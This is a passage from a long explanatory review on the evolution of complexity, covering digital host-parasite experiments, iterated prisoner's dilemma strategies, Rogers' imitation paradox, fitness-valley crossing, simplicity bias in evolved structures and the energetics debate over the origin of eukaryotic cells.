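| Partner donates 25% | 2 times | 2 times | 9 of 50 |
| Donated time is worth no extra | 1.75 times | 2 times | 6 of 50 |

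The calculation leaves out the extra steps a harder function takes and the chance that a host jumps straight to a function with a much larger reward. The result also depends on limiting hosts to one function. When hosts could perform several, they kept NOT because of the partnership and also evolved complex functions.

Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues found a similar effect in *Saved by the Symbiont*, another 2026 preprint, when partners protected hosts from periodic disasters. Hosts were immune to the disasters if their mutualists performed the same function as they did. Where disasters were frequent or very deadly, hosts mostly kept to simple functions that their protectors shared, although harder functions brought greater rewards. Where disasters were rarer and killed only half of the unprotected hosts, many hosts abandoned their partners for more rewarding functions.

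When the researchers killed hosts at random at the same rates, the hosts did evolve complex functions, so the need to match a partner held the others back. But the partners also helped, because under these conditions populations with no mutualists quickly went extinct.

### When the benefit runs out

In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues gave all functions the same reward and used parasites that made disasters deadly for hosts with a matching function. When disasters were frequent, some hosts evolved XOR or EQU. None did when the researchers killed hosts at random instead, so a high death rate wasn't enough unless the deaths fell on hosts that the parasites could match.

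These gains often didn't last. When hosts evolved a hard function, the parasites that could no longer match them went back to the easiest functions, and fewer hosts died. In one run, hosts then lost XOR several times, and each time deaths rose and XOR returned. Stringmol's replicators likewise lost some of their defences once parasites were rare.

Zaman and colleagues tested this by removing all the parasites halfway through some runs. The hosts ended up much simpler than those that kept their parasites, though still more complex than those that had never had any. The researchers also started some populations with EQU. Complexity fell in these even with parasites present, because the easy functions were unused at first and hosts could escape the parasites by switching to them. It then levelled off well above its level in populations without parasites. Parasites therefore held complexity at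 about the same level whether the hosts had started with NOT or EQU.

In all the cases where complexity grew well beyond what random change would produce, it continued to bring an advantage. The programs of Adami and Lenski were in an environment that rewarded many different calculations. The others usually faced an opponent that kept adapting to whichever hosts were common. Such opponents are hard to get rid of in nature, where nearly every organism has parasites, but they can disappear in a simulation. In 12 of Zaman's 50 runs with parasites, the parasites went extinct, after which a simpler host could have replaced a complex one without being infected.

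## Do simple strategies beat complex ones in evolutionary games?

Two agents with identical bodies can differ in how they decide what to do. One might react the same way every time, while the other consults a record of past encounters. The more elaborate rule uses memory and computing time, or brain tissue in an animal, so it has to improve decisions enough to justify using them. Game theorists have mostly used a single game to study whether it does.

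### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The usual payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. If the same players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did earlier, and cooperating can earn a player more than defecting. In evolutionary versions of the game, strategies with higher average payoffs leave more copies.

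One measure of a strategy's complexity is its memory, the number of past rounds it uses to choose a move. A memory-one strategy uses only the last round, which has four possible outcomes, so its opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, describe it completely. A memory-two strategy needs 16 such probabilities, and a memory-three strategy needs 64.

The other common measure is the number of states in a finite automaton, a machine whose state determines its next move and changes in response to the opponent. A strategy can be simple by one measure and complex by the other. For example, Fool Me Once forgives one defection and defects forever after the second. It needs only three states, but remembering a fixed number of recent rounds is never enough, because the first defection may have happened long ago.

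### Tit For Tat

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated game. Tit For Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, won both. *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls the second win surprising because the new entrants knew the 14 earlier strategies, and many of their programs would have beaten Tit For Tat in the first tournament. The second tournament had 63 entries, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), which reran their original code.

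Tit For Tat never scores more than its opponent in a match, because it never defects first. It does well because both players score highly when it meets another cooperative player. In a match of 200 rounds, two Tit For Tat players get 600 points each, while two unconditional defectors get 200 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 204 and Tit For Tat gets 199. In a large population of these two types, Tit For Tat therefore has the higher average only if it makes up more than one in 397 players. This is an example of frequency dependence, where a strategy's success depends on how common it is.

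*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Tit For Tat's success encouraged researchers to concentrate on memory-one strategies. An unconditional cooperator is simpler than Tit For Tat, needing one state instead of two, and it gets the same 600 points per match in a population of Tit For Tat players who make no mistakes. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread by chance, and once there are enough of them, defectors can invade. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* notes that this kind of drift prevents any equilibrium of the repeated game from being evolutionarily stable.

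### Automata that pay for each state

If each state reduces a strategy's payoff even slightly, unconditional cooperators do better than Tit For Tat and can spread without relying on chance. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) analyses players who choose the machine with the highest average payoff and, if several tie, the one with the fewest states. It shows that permanent cooperation can't be the outcome if each machine must remain the best choice at every stage of the game. A player who never needs to punish saves a state by dropping the ability to do so, which makes it safe for the other player to defect.

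*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) extended the analysis to other ways of weighing a machine's payoff against its number of states. In 1992, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson added a preference for small machines to an evolutionary model and found that evolution could favour machines that cooperate in the long run.

For example, suppose a machine defects twice and then keeps cooperating, but starts again whenever its partner's move differs from its own. It needs three states and uses all of them when it plays a copy of itself. Two copies soon earn 3 points per round. An unconditional cooperator earns nothing against this machine, because the machine won't cooperate until its partner has defected twice. An unconditional defector earns 1, 1 and 5 in a repeating cycle, or about 2.3 per round. The machine can't drop a state without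 losing points, so a small penalty per state doesn't eliminate it. Such a penalty removes idle states, which can leave quite a complex machine in place.

A larger penalty for complexity can still destroy cooperation. *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma* describes simulations in which a population that mostly defected evolved to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised large machines, but survived when it penalised machines for switching states often. Machines that cooperate steadily rarely switch states, so the second penalty would have little effect on them.

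### Press and Dyson's theorem

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a player gains nothing from remembering more than its opponent does if the two play the same game indefinitely and the opponent's strategy is fixed. This is the best-known mathematical argument for short memories, and it doesn't assume that a longer memory has any drawback.

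Call the forgetful player X and the one with the longer memory Y. Let H be the recent history that both remember. X's next move depends only on H, and so, once H is given, it is independent of anything that only Y remembers. The long-run frequency of each pair of moves, x and y, is therefore

the sum over all H of P(H) × P(x given H) × P(y given H)

The last term averages Y's behaviour over all the older histories that could have preceded H. A shorter-memory player who used those average probabilities would produce the same frequencies, and both players' scores depend only on those frequencies.

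For example, suppose that X remembers only the last round and that Y defects after every tenth instance of mutual cooperation, which requires Y to keep count. X can't react to the count, so both players would get the same long-run scores if Y instead defected with a 10% chance after each instance of mutual cooperation.

The theorem shows only that some short-memory strategy does exactly as well as Y's long-memory one, and Y still has to find it. Press and Dyson note that Y must first play or simulate the long-memory strategy to calculate the right averages. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) suggests that players who can estimate an opponent's strategy may still have an advantage. So a long memory can help a player learn which simple rule to use, even if the player no longer needs that memory afterwards.

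Press and Dyson also found memory-one strategies that can extort an opponent. One of them guarantees that X's score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as Y's does. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives X an average of about 3.73 points per round and Y about 1.91. If Y adjusts its play in small steps to raise its own score, it raises X's score even more.

Some readers took this to mean that extortion would win in evolution, and the mathematician Mike Shulman complained about the hype in a blog post that year. But a strategy that spreads has to play copies of itself. When two extortioners meet, each tries to get three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. They get 1 point per round, while pairs of cooperators get 3. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates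 that winning isn't everything*, found that common strategies easily outcompete extortioners, unless extortioners have extra information that lets them recognise one another.

### Longer memories in populations

Mistakes give players another reason to remember more. When two Tit For Tat players meet, one accidental defection sets off alternating retaliations. Over a long enough match, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the mistakes are, and average only 2.25 points per round. Win-stay, lose-shift, another memory-one strategy, solves this problem. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation.

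In the early 1990s, the physicist Kristian Lindgren ran simulations in which players sometimes made mistakes and mutations could lengthen a strategy's memory. Strategies that remembered several rounds came to replace those with shorter memories. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* later extended the mathematical analysis to strategies with any length of memory and games with more than two players.

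A population also contains information that a match between two players doesn't. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) point out that a player with a record of its past matches can work out which opponents share its strategy and how common that strategy is.

Suppose that a group of newcomers with population share f invades a large population of Tit For Tat players, that nobody makes mistakes, and that matches are long enough for the first round not to matter. If the newcomers cooperate with everyone, all players average 3 points. If they cooperate with one another but defect against the rest, their average is 3 × f + 1 × (1 − f), and the Tit For Tat players' average is 1 × f + 3 × (1 − f). The newcomers' advantage is therefore

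4f − 2

It is negative while they make up less than half the population and positive when they make up more. Their best plan is to cooperate with everyone until they reach half, then defect against the others. A memory-one strategy can't follow this plan because its moves can't depend on f, their share of the population.

Lee and colleagues built a player that spends its first ten rounds against each opponent making the moves that reveal most about the opponent's strategy. Copies recognise one another because they make the same opening moves. The player then cooperates with copies and uses its estimates of other opponents' strategies to choose how to treat them. The researchers put one such player among 99 opponents of a single type, with 5% of all moves going wrong, and ran each combination at least 10,000 times.

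A mutant with no advantage would take over about 1% of these populations. The new player took over about 58% of the populations of unconditional cooperators, 44% of those playing Tit For Tat, 5.5% of those made up of unconditional defectors, and only about 2% of those playing win-stay, lose-shift. None of the six memory-one strategies in the main comparison took over a population of the new players.

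The result is strong evidence that Press and Dyson's theorem doesn't carry over to populations, but the simulations favoured complexity in two ways. First, the player's memory and calculations carried no fitness penalty. Second, only one of the 100 players was replaced per generation, and each pair played one round per generation, so a typical player had about 100 rounds with each opponent. Using ten rounds to investigate an opponent would be much harder to justify if the two met only a dozen times.

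### Tournaments won by trained strategies

Axelrod's entrants had to design their strategies by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues used evolutionary algorithms and a related method to train strategies against more than 170 opponents. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with matches of 200 rounds. The top 11 were all trained strategies, and Tit For Tat never won.

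The researchers also ran the tournament with a 5% chance that each move would go wrong:

| Strategy | Points per round, no mistakes | Points per round, 5% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table using the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two | 2.955 | Outside the top 15 |
| 16-state machine | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine trained with mistakes | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| 4-state machine | 2.910 | 2.393 |
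| Trained memory-one strategy | 2.901 | Outside the top 15 |
| Desired Belief Strategy, the best human design | 2.857 | 2.573 |

Harper and colleagues conclude that complex strategies can be very effective, contrary to "community folklore", but are hard for people to design. If so, Tit For Tat succeeded early on partly because its complex rivals were weak.

Without mistakes, however, the benefit of complexity was small. The trained memory-one strategy scored 98% as much as the winner. If remembering more had lowered the winner's score by over 0.054 points per round, it would have lost to the simpler strategy. With mistakes, complexity helped more, but only if it suited the conditions. The Desired Belief Strategy, which models its opponent and was designed to cope with mistakes, came first but took six times as long to run as the 16-state machine trained with mistakes. The 16-state machine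 trained without mistakes did slightly worse than the 4-state one. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) describes a similar effect in evolution, where organisms too complex for their environment suffer from something like overfitting, in which a statistical model fits old data too closely.

The trained strategies also had the advantage of practising against many of the opponents they later met. A tournament also doesn't let successful strategies multiply and change the field. When Harper and colleagues trained strategies to take over a population rather than to score points, two of them evolved a "handshake", a series of moves that lets copies recognise each other. The player built by Lee and colleagues identifies its own type in the same way.

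### Imitators and learners

Agents with simple rules can also succeed by using information that agents with complex rules have gathered. The anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled this in 1988. In his model, learners lose some fitness by finding out which behaviour currently works, while imitators avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. The environment sometimes changes, and the old behaviour then stops working.

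Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 10 points, learning it costs 4, and the environment changes in 20% of generations. Learners always get 6. The first imitator copies a learner, is right 80% of the time and gets 8 on average, so imitation spreads. But imitators increasingly copy other imitators, whose information may be several generations old. If p is the share of learners, the imitators' long-run chance of being right, q, is given by

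q = 0.8 × (p + (1 − p) × q)

When half the population are learners, imitators are right 67% of the time and get 6.7 points. When only a quarter are learners, imitators are right half the time and get 5. When 37.5% are learners, imitators are right 60% of the time and get 6 points, the same as learners. If either type becomes more common than it is at that point, it does worse than the other and declines.

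Everyone then gets 6 points, the same as if nobody imitated. This is called Rogers' paradox, because one would expect free information to make the population better off. In a simulation in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), the mixed population also settled at about the level of adaptation that learners reach alone.

How many learners remain depends on how often the environment changes. With the same payoffs, the shares are:

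| Generations in which the environment changes | Learners at the balance |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 40% or more | All |

In a constant environment, once a few learners find the right behaviour, imitators can copy it indefinitely. When the environment changes often, copied information is so unreliable that imitation can't spread even when imitators are rare.

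A more complex rule can do better than both. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes critical learners, who copy a behaviour, check whether it works, and learn for themselves if it doesn't. If everyone in the example did this, 80% of copies would work and only 20% of individuals would lose 4 points by learning for themselves. The average score would be 9.2 points, minus the points lost by checking. A plain imitator in that population would get 8, so critical learners could keep imitators from spreading as long as they lost less than 1.2 points by checking.

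### Simple agents with a decision centre

In *The Simplicity Paradox*, Lazebnik (2026) asks why evolution doesn't make everyone well informed if information is so useful. His model compares a society of uniformly complex agents with one whose simpler agents rely on a specialised decision-making centre. The second society can do better when it saves more by having simpler agents than it loses through reduced autonomy and imperfect delegation.

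For example, suppose that 100 complex agents each gain 10 points from good decisions and use 4 points to make them, which leaves 6. In the other society, 99 agents each use only 0.5 points to follow simple rules, but they lose 2 points by following the centre's decisions, so they keep 7.5. If each follower gives the centre 1 point, the followers still have 6.5 each. The centre receives 99 points from them and gains 10 from its own decisions. If it uses 50 points to run, it has 59 left.

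Someone has to be willing to run the centre. Lazebnik argues that the centre can gain more than it would in the complex society, through rents, status, control or better information. But if the centre in the example charged more than 1.5 points, its followers would be better off deciding for themselves. Even then, the society with the centre might have the higher total, so the total alone doesn't show whether simple agents would choose to stay.

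Imitation can also help a group make complex decisions without a well-informed central decision-maker. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026) presents a model in which self-interested imitators evolve accurate collective decisions that pass through several layers. The group's decision procedure can be much more complex than the rule any individual follows.

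### When complex rules persist

Against one fixed opponent with a short memory, a simple rule can do as well as any other, and in an unchanging environment imitators can manage without learners. In these cases, the simpler rule wins if memory or learning reduces fitness even slightly.

Elsewhere, the result depends on how each rule's payoff changes as it spreads. Imitators do best when rare, so they can't eliminate the learners whose information they use. The player built by Lee and colleagues gains more from recognising its copies as they become common, which helps it take over completely. This frequency dependence can preserve a complex rule as a minority or help it replace simpler ones, but it can also keep a better rule out. A single Tit For Tat player among a thousand defectors will lose, even though a population of Tit For Tat players would earn three times as much as the defectors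 do.

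## Can evolution get stuck at a local optimum?

A lone Tit For Tat player fails among defectors because its strategy works only when others use it too. Mutations within a single genome can fail in a similar way, because two changes that are useful together may each be harmful alone. Selection then tends to eliminate carriers of the first change before the second appears. A better design may therefore never evolve, whether it is simpler or more complex than the existing one.

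### Peaks and valleys

In the early 1930s, the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape to picture this problem. Each possible genome is a point on a map, genomes that differ by one mutation are neighbours, and the height of each point is that genome's fitness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "design space" extends the map from genomes to all possible designs, including those of artefacts.

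For example, a cell might have two pumps, one that brings salt in and one that pushes it out. Losing only one would upset the cell's salt balance, but losing the other as well would restore the balance and save the energy that both pumps used.

| Pumps in the cell | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 |
| Outward pump only | 0.99 |
| Inward pump only | 0.50 |
| Neither | 1.10 |

The cell with both pumps is at a local optimum, because losing either one lowers its fitness. The cell with neither is at a higher peak, but it is two mutations away, across a fitness valley of cells with one pump. Selection acts only on differences between individuals that already exist, so a cell that has lost one pump doesn't benefit from the gain that losing the other would bring. A population that starts with two pumps therefore keeps them, and more generally, evolution by small steps reaches the nearest peak,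 which may not be the highest.

In this case the simpler design is better. But each mutation could instead add half of an enzyme that works only when complete. The landscape would again have two peaks, and the more complex cell would be at the higher one.

### Ways round a valley

A map with two sites leaves out most of the routes open to a real genome. Suppose a third mutation thickens the cell wall and raises fitness to 1.01. If the thicker wall protects the cell from changes in salt, losing the inward pump might then raise fitness to 1.02, and losing the other pump might raise it to 1.12. Every step on this route raises fitness, so the cell with two pumps was not at a local peak once the third mutation is included.

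Extra sites don't always help, though. Suppose that each site has two versions and that fitness is completely random. With L sites, a design has L neighbours, so the chance that it is better than all of them is 1/(L + 1). That chance falls from one in three with two sites to one in 21 with twenty, but twenty sites allow about a million designs, so there are roughly 50,000 peaks where evolution can get stuck. Real landscapes are smoother and have fewer peaks, because similar genomes usually have similar fitness.

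*Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016) mentions work by Wagner and colleagues suggesting that many traits are connected by chains of neutral mutations, which don't change the organism's traits. A population can drift along such a chain without losing fitness.

The landscape can also change with the environment. If the water became less salty for a few thousand generations, losing one pump might stop being harmful, and the valley would disappear for a while. Biologists call such a changing landscape a seascape. *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity* (2026) points out that the speed of adaptation then matters, because it determines how far a population gets before the next change.

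Differences between genetically identical cells can help a population cross a fitness valley, even in a constant environment. *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* (2018) models cells that sometimes switch to another state in which the first mutation does no harm. Within a certain range of rates, switching can shorten the wait for the best genome by many orders of magnitude, even if the other state is less fit than the original one. Sex also affects valley crossing, since it can combine mutations from different parents or separate them again. In the sexual model of *Game changing mutation* (2025), a single new mutation may be enough for a population to cross a valley.

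### How long a crossing takes

When none of these routes is available, a population has to go through the valley. Consider N individuals, each with a chance μ per generation of acquiring a particular mutation with an advantage s. Each generation produces N × μ new mutants, but most of their lineages die out by accident while they are still rare. The chance of escaping this is roughly proportional to s, so lasting lineages appear at a rate of about

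N × μ × s

To cross a valley, a lineage with the first mutation has to produce the second before it dies out. If the first mutation lowers fitness by δ, the lineage shrinks by that share every generation and includes on average

1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … = 1/δ

individuals in total. Each of them has a chance μ₂ of acquiring the second mutation. If s is now the advantage of having both, successful crossings begin at a rate of about

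N × μ × s × (μ₂ ÷ δ)

In a population of 100 million with mutation rates of one in 100 million, a single mutation with a 10% advantage establishes itself at a rate of 0.1 per generation, a wait of about 10 generations. If the population must first cross a valley with a cost of 1%, the rate is multiplied by 0.00000001 (the mutation rate) ÷ 0.01 (the cost), or one millionth, so the wait becomes about 10 million generations. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) includes an extra factor of two in both rates, which halves both waits but doesn't change the ratio between them.

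Each further harmful step multiplies the wait by another million:

| Mutations needed | Wait with 1 million individuals | 100 million | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, beneficial | 1,000 generations | 10 generations | Less than one generation |
| Two, the first harmful | 1 billion | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Three, the first two harmful | 1,000 trillion | 10 trillion | 1 billion |

Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes would go through ten million generations in about 380 years, though few bacteria in nature keep up that pace. A species with 25-year generations would take 250 million years. These figures cover only the time until a successful lineage appears. If that lineage has a 10% advantage, it then needs another 150 to 200 generations to take over a population of 100 million.

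The approximation holds only if the first mutation is clearly harmful, lowering fitness by far more than 2√(μ₂ × s), which is about 0.006% here. If the first mutation is neutral, its lineage can drift for much longer, and Ochs and Desai's formula gives a wait of about 16,000 generations, compared with 5 million when the mutation lowers fitness by 1%. The population must also be large enough (more than about 580 individuals in this example) that the harmful mutation can't take over by chance.

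The calculation also assumes small selective effects, a constant population size and asexual reproduction. It requires that the environment stay the same during the wait and that no other mutation change the fitness landscape first. These last two assumptions are reasonable over ten generations but very doubtful over ten million.

### When an easier improvement is available

Suppose a third mutation improves the cell's two pumps and raises fitness by 5%, but makes the cell unable to live without them. The population can now take this easy improvement or cross the valley to the better design, but not both. Ochs and Desai analyse this choice. They call the path through the valley complex because it takes several steps, whether or not the resulting organism has more parts.

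They find that populations of intermediate size are the least likely to cross. In a very small population, a harmful mutation can take over by luck. With ten individuals, a new mutation that reduces fitness by 1% has a 9.1% chance of taking over, close to the 10% chance of a neutral one. The 5% improvement has a 15% chance. With a thousand individuals, the harmful mutation's chance is about four in 100 billion.

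Very large populations cross in a different way. They always contain some carriers of the first mutation, and one of these may acquire the second before the easy improvement has spread. For large populations, Ochs and Desai derive the probability of crossing as

1 − e^(−2NΓ)

where Γ combines the mutation rates, the advantages and the cost of the first step. If the far design has a 10% advantage and the other numbers are the same as before, the formula gives an even chance of crossing at about 1.6 trillion individuals. That is roughly the number of bacteria in a litre or two of dense culture. A population of 100 million would cross less than once in 10,000 such choices.

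Experiments with bacteria are consistent with part of this argument. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* (Rozen, Habets et al., 2008) compared small and large populations that evolved on either simple or complex mixtures of nutrients. Small populations were at a disadvantage on the simple mixture, but on the complex one they followed more varied paths and could end up fitter than the large populations, in which the mutations with the biggest immediate benefits almost always outcompeted others.

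A large population can gain some of the same advantage by splitting into groups linked by migration. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) models how one group can cross a valley and then spread the fitter genotype to the rest. Splitting speeds up the crossing considerably only if each group is small enough for the harmful mutation to take over by chance.

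### Complexity in small and large digital populations

LaBar and Adami tested whether population size has a similar effect on the growth of complexity. They used Avida, the digital world in which Adami, Lenski and others had studied self-copying programs. They started with a minimal program of 15 instructions and ran 100 populations at each of several sizes, from 10 to 10,000 individuals, for 250,000 generations.

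The smallest and largest populations evolved the longest genomes, with medians of 35 and 36 instructions. Populations of around 50 evolved the shortest. In small populations, many of the added instructions were slightly harmful and had spread by chance. In the largest, nearly all the added instructions had been beneficial when they appeared. Beneficial additions were rare, but a large population produces more mutations and so gets more of them.

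The longer genomes also gave programs more material for evolving new abilities. Programs could perform a median of four calculations in populations of 10, one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and zero at the other sizes in the main comparison.

These figures exclude populations that went extinct. Of the 100 smallest populations, 47 died out because their growing genomes accumulated so many harmful mutations that none of their offspring could survive. Longer genomes also mutate more often, which helped the surviving populations evolve new abilities. When LaBar and Adami held the mutation rate per genome constant, none of the smallest populations died out, but their median number of abilities fell from four to two.

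The advantage of small populations also depended on gaining instructions as often as losing them. When deletions were nine times as common as insertions, this advantage disappeared, and only the largest populations had a median above zero. Deletions outnumber insertions in many real organisms, especially bacteria, so few bacteria are likely to become more complex through small population size. Because the original program was already minimal, the experiment couldn't show how often chance would lead a complex population to a simpler design.

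### Why simple structures appear more often

The two designs can also differ in how many genomes produce them. If a million different genomes build one shape and only ten build another, random mutations will produce the first far more often, even if both are equally useful.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) argues that the common shapes usually have short descriptions. The paper compares mutation to monkeys typing at random. Monkeys typing text need 1,000 correct keystrokes to produce 1,000 alternating zeros and ones, but if a computer runs what they type as a program, they need only 21 to write an instruction that prints "01" 500 times. A genome is more like the program, because development follows its instructions to build the organism.

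Algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program, puts a limit on this effect. Let P(p) be the probability that a random genome produces structure p, and let K̃(p) be an estimate of the structure's complexity. Then

P(p) ≤ 2^(−a × K̃(p) − b)

where a and b depend on how genomes produce structures but not on the particular structure. In words, the highest possible probability falls exponentially as complexity rises. With a = 0.75 and b = 0, values that Johnston and colleagues use as an illustration, a structure of complexity 2 can have a probability of up to 35%, and one of complexity 12 can have at most 0.2%.

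The bound applies when there are many more genomes than structures and the rules that map genomes to structures are fairly simple. It only limits how common a structure can be, so a simple structure can still be rare, although Johnston and colleagues expect most randomly produced structures to be nearly as common as the bound allows.

Their first evidence comes from proteins that join into larger complexes. They measured how complicated each complex was by counting the different binding surfaces needed to assemble it. Among 34,287 known complexes, those with few kinds of surface were by far the most common and were also highly symmetrical.

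Symmetry might have been an advantage, so they also simulated evolution with square tiles that stick together, and gave every shape made of 16 tiles the same, highest fitness. There are about 13 million such shapes, but the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30% of the shapes that took over populations. Selection among 16-tile shapes can't explain this, since they were all equally fit.

RNA strands of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million shapes, but the database of natural molecules used in the study contains only 17,603. The shapes that were common in nature also tended to be common among random sequences, with a correlation of 0.71. For strands of 100 letters, sorted into broader types of shape, the correlation was 0.92.

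Their third case is a model of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast. They varied its 156 chemical parameters at random and recorded how the concentration of one key complex rose and fell. The simplest pattern they found was also the most common, and real yeast has it. This is weaker evidence than the proteins and RNA provide, because all the random values were between 0.25 and 2 times the real value, so the sampling may have favoured patterns close to the real one.

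*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) finds the same bias in Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching computer drawings that grow from a few numerical genes. It also warns that the bias will be harder to demonstrate in the development of real bodies, where biologists have much less data. Johnston and colleagues accept that the effect may be weak for traits that depend on many genes.

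The psychologists Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakarina Mundorf replied that asymmetry can be useful, as it seems to be in brains. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston and colleagues agree, and add that a structure can have a short description without being symmetrical, as the branching of the lungs does. They predict that early forms will generally be simpler than later ones, because rarer and more complex variants take longer to appear.

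The bias towards short descriptions doesn't imply that evolution favours organisms with fewer working parts, because a structure with many parts can have a short description. By Johnston and colleagues' measure, a ring of six identical proteins is exactly as complex as two different proteins joined together, because each structure needs two kinds of binding surface.

### Arriving first and winning

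A structure that appears first may still lose to one that appears later. Suppose a simple structure arises in one birth in a million and brings a 1% advantage, while a complex one arises in one birth in a billion and brings a 10% advantage. In a population of 100 million, the simple structure starts a lasting lineage about once per generation, and the complex one does so about once per hundred generations. But the simple structure needs more than a thousand generations to take over. The complex one appears long before then, spreads about ten times as fast and overtakes the simple one.

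In a population of 100,000, the simple structure establishes itself after about 1,000 generations and takes over in roughly 700 more. The complex one takes about 100,000 generations to appear. If it is still one mutation away, it eventually replaces the simple structure, but if the only remaining route goes through a fitness valley, the population may keep the simple structure indefinitely.

The bias toward simple structures that Johnston and colleagues describe can therefore decide the outcome when several structures are about equally good, when the population is small, or when the first successful structure prevents a better one from evolving. It doesn't make simple structures better competitors once complex ones are also present.

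### Why complex cells evolved only once

Bacteria's long success could mean that their design is hard to improve, or that better designs exist but evolution can't reach them. The origin of complex cells is the best-known test case. Animals, plants and fungi are all eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. All known eukaryotes share one ancestor, which arose when one simple cell came to live inside another. The inner cell's descendants are mitochondria, the structures that supply most eukaryotic cells with ATP.

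Different bacteria have versions of nearly every eukaryotic feature, including internal membranes and giant size, but few have more than one. *The energetics of genome complexity* (Lane and Martin, 2010) argues that bacteria lack the energy to evolve eukaryotic complexity on their own. Copying DNA takes only about 2% of a microbe's energy, but making proteins takes about 75%, so a bacterium that made ten times as many kinds of protein would need close to ten times as much energy.

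Growing larger doesn't solve the problem, because bacteria that respire make their ATP on the plasma membrane, whose area grows more slowly than the cell's volume. If a round cell becomes 50 times as wide, its surface grows 2,500-fold and its volume 125,000-fold, so it has a fiftieth as much membrane per unit of volume. Lane and Martin calculate that an average single-celled eukaryote has about 1,200 times as much power per gene as an average bacterium. If the bacterium had the same volume and number of genes as the eukaryote, the gap would be about 200,000-fold.

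Bacteria could fold more membrane inside the cell, and some do. But Lane and Martin argue that a membrane that makes ATP needs certain genes close by to control its voltage. The giant bacterium *Epulopiscium* has up to 600,000 copies of its genome spread along its membrane. Mitochondria have each kept only a tiny genome, so they provide the extra membrane with far less DNA.

On this account, bacteria are in "a local minimum in the complexity fitness landscape", a canyon with walls of rising energy demand. Lane and Martin invert Wright's picture, so the trap is a canyon instead of a peak. The merger was a way out because it joined two working cells, each with its own genes, in one event instead of through one mutation at a time.

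### The dispute over energy

Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov deny that there was any such barrier. *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017) finds no sudden rise in energy capacity between bacteria and eukaryotes. They accept that a gene uses much more energy in a eukaryotic cell, but point out that it uses a smaller share of the cell's total. Suppose a gene uses 1 of a small cell's 10,000 units of energy and 20 of a large cell's million. The large cell uses twenty times as much energy on the gene, but that is only 0.002% of its total, compared with 0.01% in the small cell.

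Selection depends on how much a gene slows reproduction, so the share of the cell's energy budget that a new gene uses seems to be the better guide to whether it can spread. *Multidomain ribosomal protein trees and the planctobacterial origin of neomura* (2020) agrees with Lynch and Marinov for this reason, and attributes the small size of bacterial genomes to the time needed to copy them. But bacteria can start a new round of copying before the last one finishes, which weakens that explanation.

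Lynch and Marinov (2018) defended their conclusions against criticism of their data in *Response to Martin and colleagues*. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, objects that Lynch's method counts the ATP a cell would have gained by burning its building materials as part of the ATP needed to make them. Martin calculates that, by this method, an *E. coli* cell would need about 44 billion molecules of ATP to divide, whereas measurements suggest that it produces about 10.5 billion. To make up the difference, the cell would have to get about 120 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose, but the real maximum is roughly 30.

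If Martin is right, Lynch's absolute figures are far too high. The effect on a gene's share of the cell's energy use is less clear, because Lynch's method inflates the estimates for both the gene and the whole cell. In Martin's comparison, the method raises the estimated energy needed to make proteins about sevenfold and membrane lipids several hundredfold. The objection could therefore matter more for claims about the energy membranes require than for claims about the burden of an extra gene.

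Lane and Martin's calculation has limits too. Its averages come from only 55 bacteria and 12 eukaryotes. *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2011) notes that eukaryotes have about 500 times as much DNA as prokaryotes but only four times as many genes, so most of the extra DNA isn't extra genes. *Breath-giving cooperation* (2017) points out that some eukaryotes that have lost their mitochondria have barely more genes than the largest bacteria, which suggests that a cell can engulf food without mitochondrial power.

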